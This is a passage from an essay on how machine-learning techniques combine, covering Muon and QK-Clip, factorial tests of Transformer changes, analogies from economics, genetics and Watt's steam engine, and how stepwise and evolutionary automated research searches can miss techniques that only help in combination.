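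The excess equals the interaction only when there are two changes. With four, it means positive interactions outweigh negative ones overall, but some pairs could still be substitutes.

A second comparison adds little confirmation because it includes the same four changes. Multiplying all the single gains since the LSTM gives a predicted factor of 21.7, while the measured factor is 7.9. Dividing the four changes out of both figures leaves about 6 in each case for the switch from the LSTM to the 2017 Transformer, so nearly the whole discrepancy comes from the difference between 3.55 and 1.33 for those four changes.

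### Muon and its partners

Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also divides each change by the gradient's recent typical size, so parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix. Ordinary updates change the matrix mainly in a few directions, and Muon adjusts each update to be about equally strong in all directions. AdamW still handles the remaining parameters, such as the numbers that represent each token.

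The Muon optimizer originally had no weight decay and worked well on small models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that its advantage shrank with larger models and more text. The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount for its size. Muon without weight decay learned faster at first, but some parameters grew very large. Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than either the original Muon or AdamW, so a short test would have missed the benefit. The paper did not report results for Adam without weight decay, so the experiment can't show whether weight decay helps Muon more than it helps Adam.

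Their other addition corrects the size of the updates. For a table with A rows and B columns, Muon's typical change to a parameter is

√(1 / max(A, B))

The typical change is 0.022 for a table of 2,048 by 2,048 but only 0.011 for one of 2,048 by 8,192. Multiplying each update by 0.2 √max(A, B), where A and B are the table's dimensions, makes the typical change 0.2 for every table, close to AdamW's. In a short test, the loss was 2.789 with this correction and 2.812 with one factor for all tables. The correction is partly tuning, since it amounts to a separate learning rate for each shape of table.

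With both additions, Muon matched AdamW in models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters while using 52 percent as much computation. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 later used both additions.

To train Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's Kimi Team had to combine Muon with another technique. Attention scores each pair of tokens by comparing a query computed from one with a key computed from the other. *Kimi K2* (2025), the team's technical report, describes a test model with 53 billion parameters in which Muon soon pushed the largest scores above 1,000. Scores this large often make training unstable, and the team saw the problem less often with AdamW.

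Their remedy, QK-Clip, acts after each training step. If the largest score S in one part of the attention layer exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies the query and key parameters by √(100/S). For a score of 400, it halves both, which brings the score down to 100. The team trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. Training a second Kimi K2 without clipping would have been very expensive, and they did not do it.

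Training with Muon does not always require clipping. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the largest score in a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model was already about 4,800 but stayed within 1 percent of that value during further training with either Muon or AdamW.

### Changing optimiser between pretraining and fine-tuning

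Liu and colleagues also ran a full factorial test of the optimiser at two stages. They pretrained one model with Muon and another with AdamW, then fine-tuned each with both optimisers on examples of good answers. The scores are percentages on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP):

| Test | AdamW at both stages | Muon in pretraining only | Muon in fine-tuning only | Muon at both stages | Additive interaction |
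|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.6 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 5.6 |
| HumanEval | 53.1 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 57.3 | 4.3 |
| MMLU | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 55.7 | 2.2 |
| MBPP | 55.2 | 55.2 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 0.1 |

On GSM8K, using Muon at only one stage either barely raised the score or lowered it, while using it at both stages raised it by 3.4 points. The two uses are therefore close to strict complements. However, each score comes from a single run, and with 1,319 questions, each GSM8K score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the interaction measured on it could easily be chance.

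Another experiment gives the GSM8K result some support. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model pretrained by Alibaba, it scored 85.8 percent on GSM8K with Muon and 89.8 percent with Adam. Someone who tried Muon only for fine-tuning would have had little reason to keep using it.

### Gradient descent and batch size

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, show that how well gradient descent trains Transformer language models depends on the batch size. Researchers had long regarded plain gradient descent as unsuitable for these models. The paper compares Adam with gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, on a model with 160 million parameters trained on 1.3 billion tokens. With the learning rate and momentum tuned for both optimisers, gradient descent with momentum matched Adam at a batch size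 of 64 text sequences but fell behind as the batch grew.

With a fixed amount of text, larger batches mean fewer steps. In this experiment, a batch of 64 allows about 40,000 steps and a batch of 1,024 about 2,500. Adam makes more progress per step when the batch is larger, up to a point, but gradient descent gains very little. When Srećković and colleagues allowed more steps, gradient descent caught up. It even beat Adam on a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 850,000 steps with a batch size of 16.

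Adam and large batches are complements. Developers need large batches to spread training over many chips, so Adam remains the practical choice. The benefit of clipping the gradient, which limits its overall size, also depends on batch size. Gradient descent did equally well with or without clipping at small batch sizes but diverged without it at large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues used the recommended settings with a batch size of 64 and still found that gradient descent needed 1.67 times as much computation as AdamW. They found it nearly impossible to scale up gradient descent with batches larger than 128.

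### Changes that do not carry over

Many published improvements disappear when other researchers test them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of changes to the same 223-million-parameter Transformer, mostly one at a time. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly simple, added parameters or computation, or were invented in the codebase used for the test.

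The last group may have benefited from unnoticed features of that codebase, such as how it sets the initial parameters. If so, adding each one alone to another codebase would not show its value. But the same pattern would appear if the original gains had come from chance or a weak baseline. Fedus and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

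Fedus and colleagues kept the training settings fixed for almost all the changes, arguing that a useful improvement should not depend heavily on them. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Only two improved on its original result. The better of these reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. This check of the effect of tuning covered only one technique.

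SwiGLU did lower the final loss, from 1.838 to 1.789, and RMSNorm lowered it to 1.821. Gundlach and colleagues reverted both, among other components, so at least these two can help when added alone. However, the baseline already normalised before each layer, so it was not quite the 2017 design.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran similar tests on 19 newer changes and combinations. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and averaged accuracy over 12 benchmarks. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only two beat the baseline. One of the two, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. They did not tune the settings for each change, so some of the failures may have been avoidable.

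The results include a test of two changes to attention, each alone and both together. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before comparing them, and selective attention lets the model learn to ignore distracting tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, QK-Norm alone raised average accuracy by 0.5 points and selective attention alone by 0.4, but both together raised it by only 0.2. At 3 billion, the gains were 1.4 points for QK-Norm, 1.1 for selective attention and 1.2 for both. The two changes look like substitutes at both sizes, but the evidence at 3 billion is weak because the baseline was run only once. All seven promising changes beat that run by at least 0.9 points, so it may have scored low by chance.

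### Apparent interactions that come from the experiment

Poor tuning can make a pair of techniques seem better than it is. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes a new form of weight decay for Muon and other optimisers. When the learning rate falls to half its peak, ordinary weight decay also falls to half strength, while the new form falls to a quarter.

*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) compares the two forms after tuning the learning rate and weight decay for both. The share of the new form's advantage that remained after tuning rose from about 10 percent to 21 percent as the models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters (those used for each token). The new form seems to help, but far less than it appears to without tuning.

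Tuning also affects Muon's measured advantage over AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers with carefully tuned settings. The advantage of optimisers like Muon over AdamW fell from a factor of 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Liu and colleagues' figure of 52 percent corresponds to a factor of about 1.9. They also tuned AdamW and reused its settings for Muon, so a neglected baseline doesn't obviously explain the difference.

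Random starting values can create an even larger false interaction. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) tests whether removing part of the attention mechanism changes the benefit of one treatment of the training data. The two designs used the same random seed, but their code drew the random numbers in a different order, so 53 of 140 shared parameter tables started with different values. Copying the starting values from one design to the other changed the estimated interaction from −0.69 to +0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

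### A factorial test of five changes

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, provides the most direct evidence on how ordinary improvements combine. The study trained 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes, each twice, in small models with about 51 million active parameters. The changes, with the average reduction in loss from each, were:

- **Mixture-of-experts layers**, 0.098. These also tripled the total number of parameters.
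- **Muon**, 0.051.
- **Gated DeltaNet**, 0.037. This replaced six of the eight attention layers with a memory of fixed size.
- **Extra normalisation** of each block's output, 0.019.
- **A gate** that can weaken the output of attention, −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Other layers became narrower to make room for it.

The gains mostly added up, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16. Six of the ten pairs nevertheless showed interactions larger than the estimated margin of error. Sengupta's averages imply these reductions in loss, where a negative number means that the change did harm:

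| Change | Partner | Without partner | With partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra normalisation | Mixture of experts | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Muon | Mixture of experts | 0.041 | 0.060 |
| Gate | Mixture of experts | −0.009 | 0.005 |
| Gate | Extra normalisation | −0.007 | 0.003 |
| Gate | Muon | 0.010 | −0.013 |
| Muon | Gated DeltaNet | 0.063 | 0.038 |

Four of these pairs are complements and the last two are substitutes. Extra normalisation comes closest to depending on another technique, since it helped nearly four times as much with mixture-of-experts layers as without them. But the largest of these interactions is only about 0.024, a quarter of the gain from mixture-of-experts layers alone.

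The design cannot separate the interaction between any two changes from the interaction among the other three. Sengupta notes that the results can be read as pair effects only if the three-way effects are small, and one measurement suggests that they are not. If only single and pairwise effects existed, adding the gate alone to the baseline should have changed the loss by about 0.001. It lowered the loss by 0.019, while repeated runs typically differed from their average by only 0.004. Running the other 16 combinations would show which changes are responsible.

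Sengupta tuned the learning rate for each optimiser but not for each design, so some of the interactions may also come from learning rates that suited some combinations better than others. Sengupta also measured only loss, and models with similar loss can differ greatly in ability. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one replacement for the standard attention formula raised the loss by just 2.4 percent but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 16 points.

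## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the ideas in the seven cases lacked something that more than one technique could provide, such as stable training or enough examples. In half the rows of this table, researchers later found another way to get most or all of what the partner contributed. The case of data and computing power takes up two rows.

| Idea that fell short alone | Partner | Years between them | Combinations run, out of four | Partner later replaced? |
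|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping in SimCLR | Colour distortion | 0 (AlexNet used both in 2012) | 3 | Yes, by a later system with more data |
| Very deep networks | Shortcut connections | 0 (2015) | 4 | No |
| Q-learning with a deep network | Replay and a target network | 3 and 26 | 3 | Yes, both |
| Neural networks that choose Go moves | Tree search | Unclear, both before 2016 | 3 | Not in Go, partly in formal proof |
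| Plain loss in diffusion models | Noise prediction | 0 (both in use by 2019) | 4, one too unstable to score | Yes, by other targets |
| Reinforcement learning on language models | A capable base model | More than 30 | 4, in small models | No, but better data can improve a weak one |
| Convolutional networks | Large datasets and graphics processors | 23 | Not tested | No |
| Vision Transformer | 300 million photographs | 0 (the data came first) | 4 | Mostly, by better training |

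In the three rows with three runs, the missing run is always the system with neither part. Researchers have little reason to train a system they expect to be bad, but without its score nobody can calculate the exact size of the interaction.

The years between two ideas can understate how long it took to show the value of combining them. Replay appeared three years after Q-learning, but the first DQN came 21 years after replay. AlexNet used both crops and colour changes eight years before Chen and colleagues showed how much SimCLR depended on using them together.

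### Why the partner was needed

Some techniques help others work by stabilising training. Replay and target networks reduce unstable feedback in Q-learning, and normalisation keeps the values in a deep network from becoming too large or too small. *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025) reports that, without QK-Norm, an image model with SwiGLU layers either failed to converge or needed a much smaller learning rate. Adding QK-Norm solved this, but SwiGLU then performed only marginally better than the older GeLU.

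In other cases, removing one bottleneck brought little or no benefit while a second remained. Larger batches made little difference to a four-layer reinforcement-learning network but helped deeper ones. In diffusion models, predicting noise brought no improvement when the training objective was the full variational bound, which gave most weight to noise too faint to see.

Base models and data give other techniques something to work with. Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to strengthen if the base model never produces any, and a Vision Transformer must learn from examples the assumptions about images that are built into a convolutional network.

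Search and neural networks make different errors, so each can make up for the other's. A policy network may miss the reply that refutes the move it rates highest, and search can find that reply. Without good move probabilities, which the policy network supplies, search runs too many simulations on bad moves. Playouts and the value network also make different errors.

Colour distortion closes a loophole, since it stops SimCLR from matching patches by colour alone.

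The reason a technique needs a partner suggests what could replace that partner. BYOL is not trained to tell different photographs apart, so it gains less from colour distortion than contrastive methods do. Layer normalisation can stabilise Q-learning without a target network, and playing many games in parallel can provide varied data in place of replay. Training with a convolutional teacher partly replaced the extra photographs that the Vision Transformer would otherwise have needed.

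Diffusion belongs in two groups because the plain loss also needed a target that kept training stable. Its place in the second group is provisional, since nobody has established what caused the instability.

### The minimum function

A simple model of a bottleneck is

output = min(a, b)

where the output equals the smaller of two inputs. Suppose both start at 2 and a technique can raise each to 5:

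| | b = 2 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a = 5 | 2 | 5 |

If a system's output equals the lower of two inputs, both at 2, and each of two techniques raises a different input to 5, either technique alone leaves the output at 2 because the other input still limits it. Using both raises the output by 3, so the whole gain comes from their interaction. In leave-one-out tests, each technique would appear to add 3 points, for a total of 6, which is twice the actual gain.

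The two inputs can start at different values. If the output equals the smaller input, and a is 2 and b is 4, raising only a to 5 lifts the output from 2 to 4, while raising only b to 5 leaves it at 2. Tested alone, the technique that raises a looks useful and the one that raises b looks worthless, but the output cannot reach 5 without both.

*Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000) shows that even when two inputs are extremely dependent on each other, a firm may do best to upgrade them at different dates if each upgrade has a fixed cost. In the minimum model, the first upgrade would create spare capacity that stays idle until the second, so a test between the two dates would show no benefit from the money already spent.

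The model fits batch size and network depth fairly well, but it doesn't explain why a technique can hurt performance when used alone, as depth did without shortcuts. Subtracting a small amount from the output for each unit of a or b fixes this. If that amount is 0.1, the output is 1.6 at the start, 1.3 after raising one input and 4.0 after raising both.

The minimum function also rules out substitution, since no amount of b can make up for too little a. Real systems allow some substitution. In the ant mazes, a better training method let a 4-layer critic learn faster than rival methods did with 64 layers.

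### How the cases differ

Depth and shortcuts come closest to being strict complements, along with the two changes to diffusion models in the 2020 test. In the other cases, the parts had some value on their own. Replay and target networks each raised the score in all five Atari games, each half of AlphaGo could play at amateur level by itself, and base models were valuable before anyone applied reinforcement learning to them. SimCLR's cropping and colour distortion each taught the network something, but too little to be worth using alone.

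The cases also differ in how old their parts were. Convolutional networks were an old idea that needed new resources, while Chen and colleagues combined two familiar ways of altering photographs. None of the cases clearly combines two entirely new ideas. Noise prediction and the plain loss were new to diffusion models in 2020, but Song and Ermon had already used equivalent versions of both in score matching.

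Even residual shortcuts had precedents. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" mentions early networks with a direct connection from input to output. Highway networks, developed at about the same time as residual networks, also had shortcuts, but with adjustable gates that could close them. According to the paper, highway networks had not shown accuracy gains at depths of more than 100 layers. Residual shortcuts were always open and had no parameters, so the specific design of a partner technique may matter as much as its general purpose.

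Kaiming He and colleagues diagnosed the degradation problem first, then designed shortcuts to solve it. Their diagnosis was incomplete because it missed the role of normalisation. Gandhi and colleagues likewise identified the habits that Llama lacked before supplying them.

Chen and colleagues relied more on trial, and proposed an explanation only after one pair of alterations had stood out. Their results also show that alterations chosen by a search on one task may not be the best for another. AutoAugment, a set of alterations that an automated search had chosen for training on labelled photographs, gave their best score for that kind of training, 77.1 percent. With SimCLR it reached 61.1 percent, less than the 63.2 percent from cropping and strong colour distortion.

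### Complementarity in economics

Economists have a general theory of choices that work best together. *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) applies it to the shift from mass production to flexible factories, which combined advanced equipment with new forms of organisation. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) sets out its mathematics and uses it to interpret Japanese business practices.

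Their definition says that doing more of one activity raises the return from doing more of another. With two techniques, this means

f(A) − f(0) ≤ f(AB) − f(B)

so A gains at least as much with B as without it. Moving every term to the right gives the additive interaction, which must be zero or more.

When every pair of choices satisfies this condition, whatever the other choices are, making all the changes at once gains at least as much as the sum of the gains from making each one alone. Each change can therefore do harm alone even when all of them together help, so a firm may find that no single change helps although a different combination of practices would be much better. Milgrom and Roberts use this to explain why foreign firms that copied a few Japanese practices often failed, while some that copied many at once succeeded.

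Language models show a milder version of the same pattern. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Adam saves computation with Transformers, but that most of the best LSTMs used plain gradient descent or the RMSProp optimiser. The best optimiser depended on the rest of the system.

The theory also predicts that a change favouring one activity will encourage its complements, which then make the first activity even more worthwhile. Cheaper computation plausibly had this effect in AI. It made larger models practical, larger models made better use of large datasets, and large datasets made further computation more useful.

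The analogy is limited because the condition must hold for every pair of choices, whatever the other choices are, and Sengupta's factorial test of five changes found both complements and substitutes. Checking the condition would also require testing every combination of the choices. The definition also relies on adding and subtracting payoffs, which makes sense for a firm's profits but less sense for a Go program. The program's two networks were slight substitutes when measured in Elo points but strong complements when measured in wins against a professional.

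A manager choosing between known practices also faces an easier problem than a researcher whose technique may need another that doesn't exist yet. Milgrom and Roberts describe the account of Japan as interpretive, and it includes nothing like a factorial test of the practices.

### Sign epistasis in genetics

In genetics, an interaction between mutations is called epistasis. In sign epistasis, whether a mutation helps or harms depends on another gene or another position in the same gene. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes reciprocal sign epistasis, in which two mutations are each harmful alone but beneficial together. This is the genetic equivalent of strict complements. A population that acquires one mutation at a time must cross a "fitness valley" to get both, and often cannot.

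*Have you tried turning it off and on again?* illustrates sign epistasis with a hypothetical cell that evolves to make more ethanol. The ethanol can protect the cell against competitors, but only if the cell can tolerate it. Tolerance plays much the same role as normalisation in a deep network, because it lets the system survive a change that would otherwise damage it.

Geneticists have run larger factorial tests than most AI researchers. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* recounts how Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of five mutations in a bacterial gene for antibiotic resistance. Only one of the five raised resistance regardless of which others were present. The five mutations can be acquired in 120 different orders, but *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance* reports that natural selection could follow only 18 of them.

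The experimenters had chosen those five mutations for their large joint effect, so, like the famous successes in AI, they are unrepresentative. *Positive epistasis drives clavulanic acid resistance in double mutant libraries* took a broader sample, examining many pairs of mutations in one enzyme. In 4.5 percent of pairs, at least one mutation was harmful alone but the pair was beneficial. In 53.5 percent, at least one was beneficial alone but the pair was harmful. The first figure ranged from 0.3 to 15.2 percent between groups of mutations, so neither percentage should serve as an estimate for AI.

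Even pairs of helpful mutations often provide less benefit together than their separate effects predict. *Epistasis and the Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance* describes several studies with this result. Combining QK-Norm and selective attention in language models had a similar result.

A large interaction need not bring any benefit. In a genetic example from *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications*, a protein starts at its ideal level of activity. One mutation raises the activity and another lowers it, and each alone halves the organism's fitness. Together they cancel out and restore the original fitness. If that fitness is 1, the additive interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1, although the pair is no better than the baseline. An AI technique that doubles the size of training updates could interact in the same way with one that halves it.

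Researchers are less restricted than evolution. They can add two techniques at once, keep a failed idea in the literature for decades, and work out why it failed. The fitness valley explains why a process that makes one improvement at a time can get stuck, but it does not show that AI research must get stuck in the same places.

### Watt's engine and Wilkinson's cylinders

James Watt's steam engine is a historical example of a missing partner. In Thomas Newcomen's older engine, cold water condensed the steam inside the cylinder, so each stroke wasted heat warming the cylinder again. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which let the cylinder stay hot.

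Watt's small model worked fairly well, but his full-sized engines leaked. Roe (1916), in *English and American Tool Builders*, recounts that Watt tried to seal the piston with cork, oiled rags and old hats. One cylinder, 18 inches across, was out of round by three-eighths of an inch. The engineer John Smeaton concluded that neither the tools nor the workmen existed to make such a complex machine precisely enough.

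In 1774 John Wilkinson built a boring machine whose cutting bar ran through the cylinder and was supported at both ends. Two years later, Matthew Boulton, Watt's business partner, reported that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling. The finished engine used about 75 percent less fuel than a comparable Newcomen engine.

Precise boring was less important in Newcomen's engine because a pool of water on top of the piston could seal the gaps. In Watt's engine, the water would have cooled the cylinder and defeated the purpose of the condenser. The condenser therefore created a need for precise boring, much as Muon created a need for clipping in Kimi K2's test model.

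The parallel between Watt's engine and AI is weaker in two respects. Watt could see the steam escaping, so for most of those ten years he knew what he lacked, whereas researchers who gave up on neural networks often didn't know whether they needed more data, faster chips or a different method. Also, nobody ran a controlled test to separate the effect of Wilkinson's cylinders from that of Boulton's money and skilled workers, which arrived at about the same time, and a history of machine tools naturally gives most of the credit to the tool.

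Watt also worked around a missing partner technology rather than waiting for it. His engine of the 1780s needed something to keep the piston rod moving in a straight line. Flat metal guides would have done this, but Roe notes that the planing machines needed to make them did not exist for another thirty years. In 1785 Watt used a set of linked bars instead.

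## What a failed test says about an idea, and the search for combinations

A failed solo test is good evidence against an idea that would normally work alone, but only weak evidence if the idea needs a partner. Most failed ideas are still worthless, and no laboratory can test every one with every possible partner. The search method that takes the least work keeps only changes that help immediately, so it cannot find changes that help only in combination. Many automated research systems work roughly this way, though the strongest recent ones also revisit their failures.

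### How much to conclude from one failure

Suppose that 10 percent of new ideas are valuable with the right partner and the rest are worthless. Worthless ideas fail a solo test 95 percent of the time and pass by luck the other 5 percent. Write s for the share of valuable ideas that pass alone. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence, the chance that a failed idea is valuable is

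0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9 × 0.95)

The numbers are invented. For 1,000 ideas they give:

| Valuable ideas that pass alone | Valuable ideas that fail | Worthless ideas that fail | Chance that a failed idea is valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 40% | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% |

The last row describes strict complements. They pass alone no more often than worthless ideas do, so the test leaves the chance at the original 10 percent. Repeating the test in the same system doesn't help much either, because an idea that failed because it lacked a partner will still lack one.

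Even at 6.6 percent, retesting failed ideas is inefficient, because only about one in 15 is valuable. With 29 candidate partners for each idea, finding a valuable one could take about 440 tests, and only if the right partner is among the 29. At 1.2 percent, it could take about 2,500.

The factorial tests of language-model changes suggest that s is high for ordinary improvements, since most of the useful ones helped alone. But researchers had already published those changes as successes, so the tests provide little evidence about ideas without a published success.

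### The failures nobody remembers

Histories of AI favour failed ideas that somebody later rescued, so they can't show how often a rescue happens. In the 40 percent row of the table, there are 14 worthless failed ideas for every valuable one, and a history of rescues would leave out all 14.

Capsule networks are a failure that no one had fixed by 2023, six years after Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues built the first working version. A capsule outputs a list of numbers instead of the single number that an ordinary unit in a neural network outputs. The capsules are supposed to recognise an object by assembling its parts into a hierarchy. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that despite major efforts no one had made the design work on datasets of a reasonable size.

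Researchers disagree about what is missing. Hooker blames chips that run capsules slowly. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) suggests that too few capsules become active as the network gets deeper. It notes that capsule networks still lead on small benchmarks of objects seen from new angles, and raises the possibility that a modified version could rival Vision Transformers. Better chips or a stabilising technique might fix these problems, but neither would help if Mitterreiter and colleagues are right in finding that the networks never form the hierarchy.

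Anyone can say that a failed idea only needs to be combined with another technique. The claim is worth testing when the person making it names the other technique and explains what it would fix.

### Counting the combinations

Thirty techniques form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and more than a billion combinations in all. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* gives a rate of about 12 experiments an hour for very small training runs on one graphics processor. At that rate, running every pair once would take 36 hours, every triple two weeks, and every combination more than 10,000 years.

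Worthless combinations can also pass by chance. If 5 percent do, testing the pairs produces about 22 false successes and testing the triples about 200, and someone has to retest them all.

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a theory of economic growth on this kind of counting. In the theory, new ideas come from recombining old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to get better varieties. Weitzman concludes that the capacity to turn potential ideas into something usable ultimately limits growth more than the supply of those ideas does.

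An invented example shows how much that capacity matters. Researchers start with 100 ideas, and 1 percent of pairs yield a new one. If they can test every new pair in each round, they have about 2,000 ideas after five rounds. If they can test only 1,000 pairs per round, they have 150 after the same five rounds.

Trying more combinations also brings diminishing returns if very good ones are rare. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, uses Weitzman's count of combinations and assumes that ideas become exponentially rarer as their quality rises. The best of a billion combinations is then, on average, only about three times as good as the best of 435.

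### The blind spot of stepwise search

A stepwise search tests one change at a time, keeps it if the score improves and reverts it otherwise. If A and B are strict complements, neither improves the score alone, so the search reverts each one. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because neither change is ever in place when the search tests the other. In the 2020 diffusion experiment, such a search would have rejected both noise prediction and the plain loss.

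The search can find a pair of changes if one of the two helps on its own. In the bottleneck model with unequal inputs, it finds the pair if it raises the lower input first. If it tries raising the higher input first, it rejects that change and has to retest it after raising the lower one.

A looser rule would also keep changes that make no measurable difference. A technique that has no effect alone could then stay in the system until the technique it needs is added, but the system would fill up with changes that do nothing.

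Factorial designs avoid the problem because they test each technique alongside many others. In the version of the bottleneck model that subtracts a small amount from the output for each high input, raising one input lowers the output by 0.3 when the other is low and raises it by 2.7 when the other is high. In a factorial design, the other input is high in half the runs, so the average effect is a gain of 1.2.

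For 30 techniques, a well-chosen set of 64 runs can estimate every average effect without confusing it with the interaction of any pair. The interactions remain mixed together in groups of 14 or 15 pairs, so identifying the responsible pair takes some follow-up runs. Each technique is present in half the runs, so one that makes training collapse spoils 32 of the 64. A gain that needs three techniques is also harder to see, because any one technique's two partners are both present in only a quarter of the runs.

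Another approach is to keep a population of candidates. If selection keeps some weaker candidates, a version that A has made slightly worse may survive until a later change adds B.

Diagnosing why an idea failed saves the most tests when it works. If an idea failed because training became unstable, and only 4 of 29 candidate partners stabilise training, there are 4 combinations to try instead of 29. Shortcuts and the priming of Llama both began with a diagnosis.

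### Karpathy's 700 experiments

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published the results of a stepwise search on nanochat, his code for training a small language model. In his setup, called autoresearch, an AI agent edits the training code, runs a short training session and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

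Karpathy applied all 20 changes to a model with 24 layers, twice as many as the one the agent had worked on. The time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is a drop of 11 percent, or an average of a little under 0.6 percent per change.

gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's post, describes the improvements as additive. The selection rule favours that outcome. The agent measured each change on top of those it had already kept, and discarded any that didn't help immediately. The gains would accumulate in the same way if some later changes depended on earlier ones, so the running total can't show that they were independent. The result on the larger model is better evidence that the changes work together, because the agent had not selected them there.

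One of the finds was a multiplier to go with QK-Norm. According to Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, nanochat used QK-Norm without a multiplier, which spread attention over too many tokens. The multiplier was useful because QK-Norm was already in place. A stepwise search can complete a combination when the other half is already there.

Much of what the agent found was tuning, which older methods do well. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine search methods on the autoresearch task, each run for 24 hours with three repeats. One was CMA-ES, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of which settings should change together. The paper's hybrid, Centaur, passes that estimate to a language model, which chooses the settings in 30 percent of trials.

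Four of their scores make a rough factorial test of the searchers themselves. The measure is bits per byte of unseen text, where lower is better, and the language model is a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen:

| Who chooses the 14 settings | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (starting values) | about 0.991 |
| Language model alone | 0.9904 |
| CMA-ES alone | 0.9785 |
| Both | 0.9763 |

The language model achieved almost nothing alone, but CMA-ES did slightly better with it. The additive interaction is about 0.0016, which is less than CMA-ES's own score varied between repeats, so this is only weak evidence that the two complement each other. When Ferreira and colleagues let a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, edit the code freely, it reached 0.9770 alone, and the hybrid reached 0.9739 with the same model.

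### AlphaEvolve and other evolving programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve maintains a population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model alters some of the better programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. One edit can change several things, so the system can in principle add both techniques in a pair at once. In a search for faster matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve reached its solution through 15 edits, which changed the optimiser, the starting values, the loss and the range of settings.

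DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve's parts mainly by removing them one at a time. On matrix multiplication, results got worse without the evolutionary loop, the background information in the prompt, or the automatic improvement of prompts. They also got worse when the system could alter only the loss function, and when a single small model replaced the usual mixture of models. On a geometry problem, removing the loop or the background information had a similar effect. Because these tests changed one part at a time, they don't show which parts needed each other.

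*CodeEvolve* (2025) compares two ways of proposing new programs: refining a program using its ancestors, and borrowing from other programs in the population. Using both worked better than using either alone, which the paper calls "positive synergy". Two methods that partly substitute for each other can also produce this result, since each only has to add something to the other.

The evolutionary search may matter less than what the system can change. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with a much simpler method on nine mathematical problems. The simpler method asks a language model for a batch of programs, shows it a random selection of those that ran, and asks for more. It never favours programs with higher scores, yet it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems with the same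 $20 budget. The comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the ranking is uncertain.

A search can find a technique's partner only if that partner is in the space being searched. On one of the nine problems, every method lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482.

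Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the full records of 121 runs by four such systems. The most common kind of edit was tuning a number. Changes to a program's structure were rarer, but each was more likely to raise the score. In 13 of 15 comparisons, an ordinary tuning algorithm, given a program from the middle of a run and 24 attempts, matched or beat the run's final result.

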